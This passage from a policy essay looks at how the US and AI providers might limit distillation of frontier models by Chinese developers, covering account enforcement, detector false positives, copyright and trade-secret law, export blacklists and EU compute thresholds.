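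The companies making the accusations also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports strict chip controls and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Its figures are specific, and it says it traced some accounts to named researchers, so there is little reason to doubt that large-scale distillation took place. There is much less public evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Moonshot's plans suggest that chips still matter a great deal. It expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

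The US government has so far mostly issued warnings. In April the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek in June to avoid raising tensions with China. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese developer of open models on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

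### Who could enforce a limit?

The model's provider can act fastest because it can close an account without going to court. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's have a similar restriction. But these terms bind only the customer who agreed to them. If that customer publishes a collection of answers, other people can usually train on it without having agreed to the terms.

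This enforcement also affects legitimate customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. Toner warns that detection systems are likely to flag some normal use. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 24,000 of them used for distillation, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The detector would flag about 22,800 distillers and 19,500 ordinary customers. The security agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That seems worse than closing the account, because a wrongly suspected programmer would get poorer answers without knowing it.

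Providers could detect more abuse by sharing information with each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law permits. It recommends official guidance, followed by a legal exemption for narrow exchanges of security information. Such sharing would do customers little harm if it covered signs of abuse but not prices or product plans.

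Copyright is a weak basis for stopping distillation. US law protects only works with a human author, which a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Text that a model writes on its own therefore probably has no protection. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in the output to the customer. British law, however, can protect computer-generated works, and it treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author.

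Extending copyright to model outputs would cause wider problems. Much of the web now contains text written with chatbots, and developers would need to work out which pages belonged to which AI company. US developers would also have to explain why training on a chatbot's answers is unlawful when they defend training on novels as fair use. They could cite the *Ross* ruling against a direct competitor as a partial answer, though the text Ross copied had human authors.

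Trade-secret law might reach further. Toner suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify. An answer that a company sells to anyone is hard to describe as secret, and US law generally lets people study a product to learn how it works. The claim is stronger when the outputs include reasoning that the provider deliberately hides, or when someone lied to get access. Computer-fraud charges may fit the use of false accounts better, but US prosecutors would struggle to enforce any of these laws against people in China. A broad reading could also discourage academics, who routinely distil commercial models for research.

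The US could use export law to punish the companies involved even if a chatbot's answer isn't an export of the model. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would require the government to identify the distillers within 180 days and publish a list. Officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which would restrict their access to US technology, and the president could freeze their assets. The Just Security article favours starting with the Entity List and moving to sanctions only if the conduct continues.

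These measures would make distillation more expensive for a named company, but they can't remove what its model has already learned. Other developers can also distil that company's open-weight models without contacting an American provider. Cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and full sanctions could create legal problems for US businesses that have built products on Chinese models. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

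None of these routes is aimed at dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a student model learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals. But the student's abilities matter more than its refusals, which anyone who has the weights can remove cheaply. A provider can keep answers about weaponising a virus out of the student's training data by blocking those requests. Blocking ordinary programming questions would lose the provider its customers, though, and general programming skill seems to account for much of a model's ability to hack.

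### Should a compute threshold include the teacher?

The EU's threshold already counts computation spent on generating synthetic data. The usual estimate, which Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, also use, is two operations per active weight for each token. If a teacher with 100 billion active weights wrote all 32 billion tokens in the earlier estimate, it would use:

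2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10⁹) = 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the EU threshold, so including it would hardly ever change a student's legal position.

A regulator could instead add the compute used to train the teacher to the student's total. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, every student would be above the EU threshold, including one that cost $14 to fine-tune on a thousand answers. University groups would take on duties meant for the largest companies. Many couldn't calculate their total, because providers rarely disclose their training compute. A company that trains each model on outputs from the last would count the same early runs repeatedly.

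Counting only the student's share of the teacher's training compute doesn't help, because that share is again negligible. If the teacher wrote 100 trillion tokens for all its users, the student's 32 billion would be 0.032% of them, and its share of the compute would be 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

A simple sum can't measure what a student model gains from its teacher, so it would be more sensible to treat heavy use of a frontier model's outputs as a separate reason to test the student. A developer that trained on more than a set number of tokens from a model above the threshold would have to name the teacher and test its own model for the teacher's known dangerous capabilities. Companies that had broken a provider's terms would have a strong reason not to report their use of its outputs, so the regulator would still need the power to test a suspiciously capable model with low declared compute.
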